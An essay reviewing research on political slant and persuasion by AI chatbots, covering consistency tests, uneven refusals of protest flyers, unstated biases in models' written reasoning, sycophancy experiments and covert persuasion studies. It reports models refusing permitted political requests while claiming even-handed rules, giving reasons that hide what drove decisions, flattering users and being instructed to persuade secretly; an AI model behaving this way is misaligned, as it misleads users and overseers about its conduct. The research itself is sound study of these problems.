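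Even a reliable questionnaire wouldn't show how a model writes about a subject when nobody asks its opinion. In the policy test, Bernie Sanders's simulated preferences scored −11.4 and Donald Trump's scored +9.7. Grok 4.3 came closest to the middle of any model, at +3.0, but had the lowest sentiment consistency of the leading models. GPT-5.5 was much further from the middle, at −8.0, but treated matched topics more evenly. The shop worker at the employment office didn't ask which policy the chatbot preferred, so how evenly it writes about a subject matters more to them.

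All of these tests score one answer to one question. A multi-turn test uses a whole conversation, because people reveal themselves gradually. The worker might mention a union meeting while asking for help with a CV, and ask about the minimum wage ten minutes later. A researcher could run the same conversation again with a meeting of small-business owners in place of the union meeting, then compare the two final answers, since neither alone would show whether the earlier remark had made a difference. The consistency training study didn't test for this and lists it as a limitation.

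Multi-turn results are harder to interpret, though. If the union member gets a more favorable account of minimum-wage increases, the cause could be sycophancy, a tendency to affirm the user's views more than the case deserves, rather than a political leaning in the model. The model's earlier replies also differ between conversations, so the final question no longer comes in the same context.

### Uneven refusals

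A model can also treat sides unequally by refusing to help one of them. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Meta. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the others.

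ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press article on the study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a critical flyer about Donald Trump and about King Charles in all five attempts. It refused all five times for Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince and China's president.

These refusals often read as general rules. When Claude declined to write a flyer about Turkey's president, it added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, and in one refusal described itself as "a helpful and neutral AI assistant" that doesn't attack world leaders. But it wrote the flyer about Trump every time. A user who asked only about Xi would have seen a polite, apparently even-handed policy, with no way to know that the model didn't apply it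 to everyone.

The gap in refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of the rest, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and 0%. But GPT-5.2 refused the two groups at nearly the same rate (24% and 23%), and Grok 4 Fast never refused in either group. So a capable model doesn't have to refuse requests about restrictive places more often than others.

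Nobody outside the companies knows why the gap exists. Some refusals cited local laws, and others warned that a flyer could put people in danger. That worry is reasonable for a protest in Riyadh but less so when the user is elsewhere, and the Oversight Board sent its requests from Australia. Governments may also have shaped some of the training text, a possibility ABC News raises in connection with a separate study of answers in different languages.

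Taiwan protects political speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Speech laws alone therefore don't explain the refusals. The model may have been reacting to how sensitive a topic seemed.

The models' refusals look more like misplaced caution than sympathy for restrictive governments. When the Oversight Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive governments. When they did answer, they were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive governments, but they usually cited the danger to protesters. They were also more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. Whatever the cause, a person who wants to protest against a restrictive government gets less help. The Board tested the underlying models directly,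 so refusal rates in the companies' own apps may differ.

### Reasons the model leaves out

The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of a refusal is not a reliable account of what caused it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem under controlled conditions. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a user or auditor might hope to find any slant there.

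Arcuschin and colleagues asked seven models to decide on job, loan and university applications. Another model read 30 applications for each task and suggested details that might affect a decision. The researchers then had a model write two versions of many applications, identical except for one such detail, and compared the decisions. If a detail has no influence, approvals should switch to rejections about as often as rejections switch to approvals. When one direction was significantly more common, the researchers counted the detail as an "unverbalized bias" if the written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

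In one example, two loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4 differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. It didn't mention religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

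In the hiring task, the unmentioned effects of gender and race favoured women and Black applicants by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points in the models where they appeared. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, fair or unfair. The effects are small, and about a third of those they report have confidence intervals that include zero, so some may not be real.

These were yes-or-no decisions, not answers to political questions, so the effect sizes don't carry over to a chatbot's account of the minimum wage. The finding about reasoning is probably still relevant there. An impersonal paragraph about debt and income makes a decision look objective, but in these cases reading it carefully wouldn't have revealed what had changed the outcome.

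### Summaries that change their source

Summaries are easier to check for slant because readers can compare them with the original text. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

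Complete reversals were rare. In the news interviews, no model turned a positive text into a negative summary more than 0.1% of the time. For every model and both kinds of text, more than half of the changes were from positive or negative to neutral. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 11.2% of all the interviews went from negative to neutral and 8.6% went the other way.

In these cases the neutral tone itself distorted the original text. Suppose a customer writes an angry review of a charger that overheats, and the summary reports that the charger "has mixed thermal performance". The summary sounds more objective than the review but gives the next buyer less information about what happened. A shift in the label doesn't always mean that information was lost, since a summary can drop colourful language and keep all the facts. The model that assigned the labels may also have been inconsistent on borderline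 texts.

Alessa and colleagues also found that 5.94% of summaries resembled the beginning of the text noticeably more than its middle. If a review starts with praise and the fault comes later, this tendency could hide the fault. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are historical, but the method would work equally well on current models.

### What counts as the right baseline?

An audit of political answers usually has no original text to compare them with. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) instead counted which parties, politicians and issues appeared in responses to neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for". In the week before the European Parliament and US presidential elections of 2024, the researchers put these questions to four search engines, ChatGPT and Microsoft's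 Copilot, and collected about 4,360 pages of search results and roughly 200 chatbot answers.

In the European election, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. Small parties may not deserve an equal share of mentions, so the researchers compared the mentions with the previous election's results, current polls and coverage in popular news outlets. The radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points above its previous election result, 30 points above its polling and 17 points above its share of news coverage.

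ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than past election results or polls would justify, but not more than the news media did. Whether this counts as a slant depends on which comparison is used. A critic could reasonably object that ChatGPT gave a party far more attention than its number of voters warranted, while a defender could reply that it reflected press coverage of the biggest story of the election.

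The American results depend heavily on whether the economy is included. Issues that mattered more to Republican voters made up 83% of those in Google's results, but the figure fell to 62% when Damião and colleagues left out the economy, which voters in both parties cared about. The study also counted mentions without recording whether they were favourable, so a list of warnings about a party would have counted the same as a list of endorsements.

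These results don't necessarily contradict the questionnaires that placed models on the left, because the two methods measure different things. A model's answers could agree with left-wing statements and still mention radical-right politicians often, perhaps because the model was trained on newspapers that mentioned them often.

Most claims about slant are hard to test. When the evidence favours one side, a test that requires equal treatment of both sides will mark an accurate answer as slanted. If the press covers one party heavily, a model trained on press coverage will probably do the same. Asking users which answers seem slanted doesn't solve this, because users have political views of their own. So any single figure for how far left or right a model leans deserves little weight.

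The objection is much weaker when researchers compare a model with itself. Claude judged the same debt in opposite ways in two loan applications with identical finances, and both judgments can't be right. An advantage for minority applicants might be defensible, but the defence would need to mention religion, and Claude's reasoning didn't. The objection is weaker against the refusals for a similar reason. There may be good grounds for extra caution about protests in Thailand, but a model that writes flyers about Trump doesn't have a general rule against flyers about political figures. Comparing a summary with its source also avoids most of the problem.

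The 50 pairs of political topics fall in between. The requests had the same form, but the topics differed, and a historian could have good reasons to write differently about Karl Marx and Adam Smith. Such differences are a weaker justification for finer details, such as hedging well-supported facts about one side while stating equally well-supported facts about the other without qualification. They also can't easily explain why the same model scored 71.0% with one wording and 18.0% with another on the same topics, since the evidence about those topics hadn't changed.

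Passing a consistency test proves less than failing one, because a chatbot that gave every user the employers' side would still pass. An auditor would find that slant only by comparing the reply with the research it left out.

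## Do people take AI for an impartial source, and can they tell when it is not?

Auditors find slant by comparing many answers, which the shop worker at the employment office can't do with only one. Whether that answer misleads the worker depends on what they already assume about chatbots and whether anything in the reply reveals the slant.

### The machine heuristic

In 2008 the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar described a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic. People who use it assume, usually without noticing, that whatever machines produce is objective because machines have no opinions or interests, and therefore no motive to favour anyone. But having no motive doesn't guarantee objectivity, because a model with no stake in the minimum wage may have learned from the reports of a trade association that had one.

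Sundar thought people apply the shortcut only when a cue triggers it, such as a label or a mechanical style. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, either a machine or a human agent handled an airline booking. People gave their credit card details to the machine more readily, especially if they already believed that machines are more trustworthy than people.

Other studies from those years reached different conclusions about how much people trust algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people adjusted their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Noah Castelo and colleagues reported the same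 year that people trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice.

Most of this work was about accuracy rather than impartiality. Someone can doubt a chatbot's facts and still assume it doesn't take sides, so we can't use the mixed findings on trust to estimate how common the machine heuristic is.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls suggest that people see AI as less biased than humans. Ipsos (2024) surveyed 32 countries, and in 29 of them more people thought humans were likely to discriminate than thought AI was. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reported that 54% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, while 45% trusted other people not to.

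People rate AI less favourably when they are asked about it alone. In Verasight's survey of 1,000 people, *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025), 39% said generative AI was not a neutral tool, 35% said it was, and 26% were unsure. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that 40% of respondents in New Zealand trusted AI to be free from bias. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information.

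These questions measure different things. Verasight's "yes" option added that everything depends on how people use the tool. Many people would say that of any tool, so a respondent could choose this option and still think that chatbots give slanted answers. The Center Square asked about accuracy and bias in a single question, so the 57% would include voters who worried only about invented facts. The surveys also covered different countries, so they don't show a trend. Between about a third and a little over half of respondents took AI for an impartial source, depending on the wording, which makes it hard to claim that nearly everyone does.

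### Suspecting AI and spotting a slant

A worker who tells a pollster that AI is biased may still miss the bias in a particular reply. Suppose someone calls 80% of slanted answers slanted, but also calls 80% of fair answers slanted. This person is very suspicious but cannot detect slant, which would require calling slanted answers slanted more often than fair ones. General suspicion could even make bias harder to notice, because a worker who has heard that chatbots lean left might find a reply that repeats the employers' case especially believable.

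*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes the largest study of perceived slant, by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in the models of seven. Partisan resentment can't easily explain the perceived slant, because Democrats, the side it favours, saw it too.

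One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and readers judged it left-leaning.

Participants rated the answers without knowing which company's model had written them. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted to the left and those from xAI, Elon Musk's company, second, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. The average ratings for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

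This is good evidence that ordinary readers can notice slant, but seeing two answers side by side helped them, because the second could show what the first had left out. The study also measured only readers' opinions, and Hall acknowledges that what they see as neutral may not be factually correct.

Neutral wording may also lead readers to rate answers too highly. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. Those answers used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". In the death penalty example, a Google model also improved the content by giving strong arguments on both sides. The ratings can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the wording.

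To test directly whether people can detect slant in AI answers, researchers need to set the slant themselves. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) came close to this with a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot, each limited to certain web sources. Participants rated how far the bot's politics were from their own. In random pairs of one rating of an opposing bot and one of a like-minded bot, the opposing bot was rated more distant about 29 percentage points more often than the like-minded one. So people sensed some difference, but the ratings overlapped heavily.

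When participants could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-wing one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. If people are slower to notice a slant they agree with, choosing such a bot makes its bias harder for them to detect.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

A sycophantic model favours the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the fullest study of sycophancy's effects.

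In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Their 11,587 prompts included everyday requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and the community votes. In all 2,000, the community had voted against the poster. In one example, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because a park had no bins. The human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o wrote, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable".

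On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design, while the models' rate was 51%, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The measure excludes replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, which left only about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests for the typical model. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

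Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They preregistered all three, publicly fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a forum post and read a reply that either sided with them or criticised them. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

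| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering reply compared with critical | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

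Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. One possible reason is that the flattering model rarely mentioned the other person's point of view.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, not with a balanced answer. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so part of the gap may come from the criticism. They also chose conflicts in which either side might have a case, so a participant who left the chat feeling more in the right wasn't necessarily wrong. A balanced reply would have been the obvious third condition, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval, so users hoping for approval may mistake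 an even-handed tone for agreement.

A warm reply that sounded like a friend did not change participants' judgments of the conflict significantly more or less than an impersonal one. Style did have a small effect on trust. Flattery raised participants' belief in the model's integrity less when the reply was warm, although this result only just reached statistical significance.

Participants trusted identical advice more, and rated it higher, when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them equally whether it was labeled as human or AI. The machine heuristic would not predict this result. People who saw their adviser as more objective also responded more strongly to flattery, whichever label they had seen. The researchers measured perceived objectivity but didn't control it, so some participants may have called the advice objective because it had already convinced them.

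### How often users called the flattering model objective

Participants also described their impressions of the AI in their own words. According to the preprint's appendix, 7% of those who had received flattery and 8% of those who had received criticism called it objective, unbiased or neutral. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time).

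Whether a user called the AI objective was therefore almost no help in telling which kind of AI it was. In the live chat, neither model was objective, because both had a verdict before the conversation began.

The researchers didn't ask participants about objectivity, so the other 92% or 93% may have had views they didn't mention. GPT-4o labelled the comments, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The *Science* article says participants "frequently" described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest, which seems too strong if the rate was near 7%.

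*Beyond One-Way Influence*, a 2025 experiment, reported a similar result from direct questions about flattery. The chatbots' stated opinions moved towards those of the participants, who noticed the shift but greatly underestimated it. Participants then rated how excessively the chatbot had agreed with them, on a scale where 5 was neutral and 9 was strongly sycophantic. Standard chatbots averaged 4.6 and personalised ones 4.4, a difference that chance could easily explain.

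### Bias is easier to see in an opponent

People are much more likely to see bias in a chatbot that disagrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues asked participants how biased their chatbot was. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in total, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

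In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate some participants' views and question others'. They gave it no special instructions for a third group, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Conversations with a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a questioning one had the opposite effects. Yet participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

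The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for one side, and others simply agreed or disagreed. The one-sided facts did most to make attitudes more extreme, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. The reply to the worker about job losses contains no flattery, but a worker who already opposed an increase would still be getting one-sided facts from a source that seemed fair.

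Psychologists documented this pattern long before chatbots existed. In 1985 Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought it favoured the other side. People tend to treat their own view as neutral, which would explain why they see coverage that differs from it as biased.

People can sometimes see bias that favors their own side, since Democrats called many answers left-leaning in the study by Westwood and colleagues. The tasks may explain why Rathje's results were different. Westwood's participants were comparing two answers to a set question and had been asked to look for slant, whereas Rathje's were defending their own opinions in conversation.

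Perceived bias appears to affect trust. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries and found that users who saw more bias in AI trusted it less for emotional support. Its measure of bias included pushing a single viewpoint and making prejudiced assumptions about the user. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the perception of bias or the distrust came first, but an experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) suggests that a warning about bias can make a chatbot less convincing.

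### Asking a chatbot for the verdict

What people ask of chatbots also suggests how they see them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied personal questions that have no agreed answer. They distinguish requests for a verdict, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", from requests for help with thinking, such as asking what might make the criticism fair or unfair. They describe people who ask for a verdict as treating the chatbot as an oracle.

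Researchers used a language model to classify about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, one of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and a smaller one from 2026. People asked for a verdict in more than 90% of requests where they wanted to understand themselves or others, or to judge whether something was right, and in about 45% of requests where they were choosing what to do. In the 2026 collection, men, people aged 34 or under, and those who used AI at least weekly asked for verdicts more often.

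Another 52 people donated chat histories containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within each person's personal questions, the odds of asking for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. But verdict requests didn't grow as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them, which the study also counts as oracle use.

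The donors underestimated their oracle use. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked eight ways of using a chatbot by how often they did each. When a kind of oracle use was among a donor's three most frequent uses, the donor ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent use. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

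Some of the mismatch may have arisen because donors understood the categories differently from how the classifier applied them, although 92% of donors agreed afterwards that the report was accurate. The sample was also small, and it was unusual because the researchers recruited only people who regularly asked ChatGPT or Claude personal questions.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues tested whether people treat AI differently from a human adviser by asking 520 participants to discuss a decision they were unsure about. In half of the conversations, the partner was labelled as AI and was GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the rest, participants thought they were talking to another person, but the partner was one of the same models posing as a human, with delays before its messages to make it convincing.

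Requests for a verdict made up 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. This gap can't be attributed to the label alone, because the models had different instructions in the two conditions and so behaved differently. The researchers therefore also compared participants' second messages, sent after a single reply, and still found a gap (16.9% and 7.9%). But even one reply could have influenced what people wrote.

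People may ask a chatbot for a verdict for reasons other than believing it is impartial. It is free and available at any hour, and many people would feel awkward demanding a decision from a stranger. The machine heuristic gives AI authority because it seems to have no feelings or loyalties, but the experiment suggests that something else is also involved. Before the conversation, participants in the AI condition gave a metaphor for AI, and another model rated how warm the metaphor was. For each standard deviation of extra warmth (a measure of how far the ratings spread around their average), the odds of asking for at least one verdict were 55% higher.

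## Does seeming neutral give AI more influence over beliefs?

People can still reject a verdict they asked a chatbot for. To test whether seeming neutral makes an answer more convincing, researchers would ideally keep the answer the same and change only how impartial its source appears. For example, they could show workers at an employment office a chatbot's reply about whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs. Half would see only the reply, while the other half would first read that the model had learned from a retailers' trade association. If the first group came away more confident that a higher minimum wage costs jobs, the neutral appearance would have made the reply more influential.

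Many experiments have shown that slanted AI text shifts opinions, but few come close to testing whether seeming neutral adds to that influence. Most compared the slanted text with different text or with no text, so its content alone could explain the shift.

### Warning people that the chatbot has a side

DiGiuseppe and Robison changed what participants believed about ChatGPT before they talked to it. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer job for citizens. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, about one of these beliefs. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

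Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens. One was blank, and another gave a general warning that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts. The third had a light warning, in which Republicans read that ChatGPT's training text leaned left and Democrats read that it leaned right. The fourth had a strong warning, which added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party.

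| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 points | – |
| General warning | Much the same as blank | None detectable |
| Light warning | 0.93 points | 23% |
| Strong warning | 0.86 points | 28% |

Among people who saw the blank screen, 34.4% reversed their view completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strong warning. It is uncertain exactly how much the strong warning reduced the chatbot's influence (the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 40%). DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) stress in the published version of the study that the chatbot kept most of its influence even with the strong warning.

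The transcripts showed little sign that warned participants stopped paying attention or dismissed the chatbot's evidence, two reactions the researchers had thought possible. People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more, which fits the theory that people look harder for counterarguments when they think an opponent is challenging them. A chatbot that seems neutral may therefore gain influence partly because users don't argue back.

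The strong warning contained only true statements, but it was slanted, because each group saw only the facts that made the company look hostile to its side. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

The chatbot was also arguing for the economists' consensus, so people who were warned kept more of their mistaken belief. The same warning might have helped the shop worker, whose chatbot gave only the employers' case. Distrust can protect users from a slanted answer, but it also makes them less likely to accept a correction.

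The experiment has two other limits. It varied what people were told about the source but gave the model the same instructions in every group, so it doesn't show whether impersonal wording persuades more than other wording. It also didn't separate the effect of seeming biased from the effect of seeming hostile to the reader's side. The general warning cast doubt on ChatGPT's neutrality without naming a side, and it had no detectable effect. A useful further test would be to tell people that ChatGPT favoured their own party. If it then persuaded them as well as before, that would suggest that persuasion fell in this study because people saw ChatGPT as an opponent, and that seeming neutral matters only because it prevents that impression.

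### When researchers only measure the belief

In an earlier experiment, people who thought AI was more objective were not significantly easier for it to persuade. For *Artificial Influence?*, Natasha Goel and colleagues (2025) had 1,690 Americans discuss a false or unsupported belief they held with GPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told each participant that they were talking to an expert on the topic, a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them, or ChatGPT. People became less certain of their belief in every group, and 29% switched to the accurate view. The supposed expert was significantly more persuasive than the supposed fellow respondent, but the partner labelled ChatGPT was not.

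This doesn't contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison, because Goel and colleagues measured people's views of AI's objectivity without changing them. People who see AI as objective may differ from others in other ways, such as how often they use it or how firmly they hold their beliefs, and these differences could hide a real effect or create a false one.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who thought they had debated an AI were more likely to have moved towards their opponent's view. But the researchers asked about the opponent only after the debate, so some people may have decided it was an AI because they had ended up agreeing with it.

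Changing the label on a message from human to AI doesn't isolate the effect of seeming neutral either, since the label also changes how competent or friendly the source seems. Results from label experiments vary. One study reports that an AI label made messages no less persuasive (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*), but other researchers have found that people are more receptive to an opposing view when they think it comes from AI.

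### The same arguments in a different tone

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) kept the arguments fixed and varied the tone. The study asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city planning to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

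An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then gave participants prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It never openly disagreed with the experts or recommended a decision, but it ended its answers by encouraging participants to reconsider the budget. In some conversations the assistant was warm, meaning it praised participants' questions and added emojis. In some it explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

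The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor analogies, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only analogies weakened this effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Tone made no detectable difference to decisions, though. In every group, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

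This is some evidence that a plain tone can make one-sided arguments more convincing, but it isn't strong. The study didn't measure whether participants thought the assistant was impartial, and emojis may have made the warm assistant look less competent. Neither warmth nor analogies changed trust significantly, so trust doesn't explain the result. Analogies made answers longer, and both warmth and analogies made them easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability, warmth alone and analogies alone no longer had significant effects.

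Other experiments, including Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, have found that conversational style has little effect. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI. Neither making the AI sound human-like nor describing it as a human expert instead of an AI tool significantly changed how much it reduced people's confidence in the belief.

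Tone may matter more when it makes partisan text sound less partisan. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote ten news headlines and descriptions to remove bias, in one study by substituting individual words. The rewrites made readers more receptive to news from the other side, though in one test only among people with low cognitive flexibility, who find it harder to consider alternatives.

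AI can also make text more credible by removing its hedges. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) compared passages about artificial sweeteners before and after they were passed between AI models about a hundred times. Readers found the later versions more credible, trustworthy and convincing, whether the original was cautious or assertive, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because turning a cautious claim into a confident one also changes its meaning.

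### Slanted text that sounds neutral

A slanted answer can influence people without sounding partisan. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of 1968 student protests for ethnic studies courses. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or a factually accurate summary by GPT-4o, written with no political instructions or with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing.

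Afterwards, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the summaries written without political instructions averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia readers, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. The deliberately liberal summaries had twice that effect.

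Nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone, so this is close to what happened to the shop worker. But the comparison shows only that the two accounts had different effects, and Wikipedia may have had a slant of its own. Both accounts presumably sounded like an encyclopedia, so the study can't show how much the neutral tone contributed. It also covered only two events and one model, which is now old.

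An AI summary can also influence people when other sources appear on the same page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results on four debated health issues to 2,004 people. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. The summaries moved attitudes towards the position they presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect was somewhat larger when they were at the top of the page than in the middle. Summaries stressing harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those stressing benefits had no significant effect on either.

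The summaries generally had more influence on people who trusted AI more. That fits the idea that seeming impartial gives AI more influence, but trust in AI also includes trust in its accuracy, and the researchers measured trust without varying it.

Biased writing assistants seem to be harder to guard against. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, researchers had 2,582 people write about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased ways to finish their sentences. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings may have worked better because people could argue with ChatGPT, whereas someone who accepts a suggested sentence is making the argument themselves and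 has no one to argue against.

A model with a political leaning does not always influence the people who talk to it. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss policies on guns, immigration, policing and taxes in three-minute chats with AI models. They chose models whose survey answers leaned left or right on each topic. When the models talked naturally, the shift in people's views towards the models' positions was −0.2 percentage points, effectively zero. Telling a model to argue for one side raised the effect by 10.6 points. People who saw AI as more neutral were not reliably easier to persuade in either case.

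Aldahoul and colleagues probably found no effect because they chose the models using questionnaires, which are a poor guide to how a model writes in a chat. Shu and colleagues compared the effects of actual texts. They also used a five-point scale, which can detect smaller changes than the choice between support and opposition that Aldahoul and colleagues used.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

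Nearly all of these studies showed people slanted text and measured the result soon afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other common features, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

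In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about personal finances or AI's effect on jobs. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

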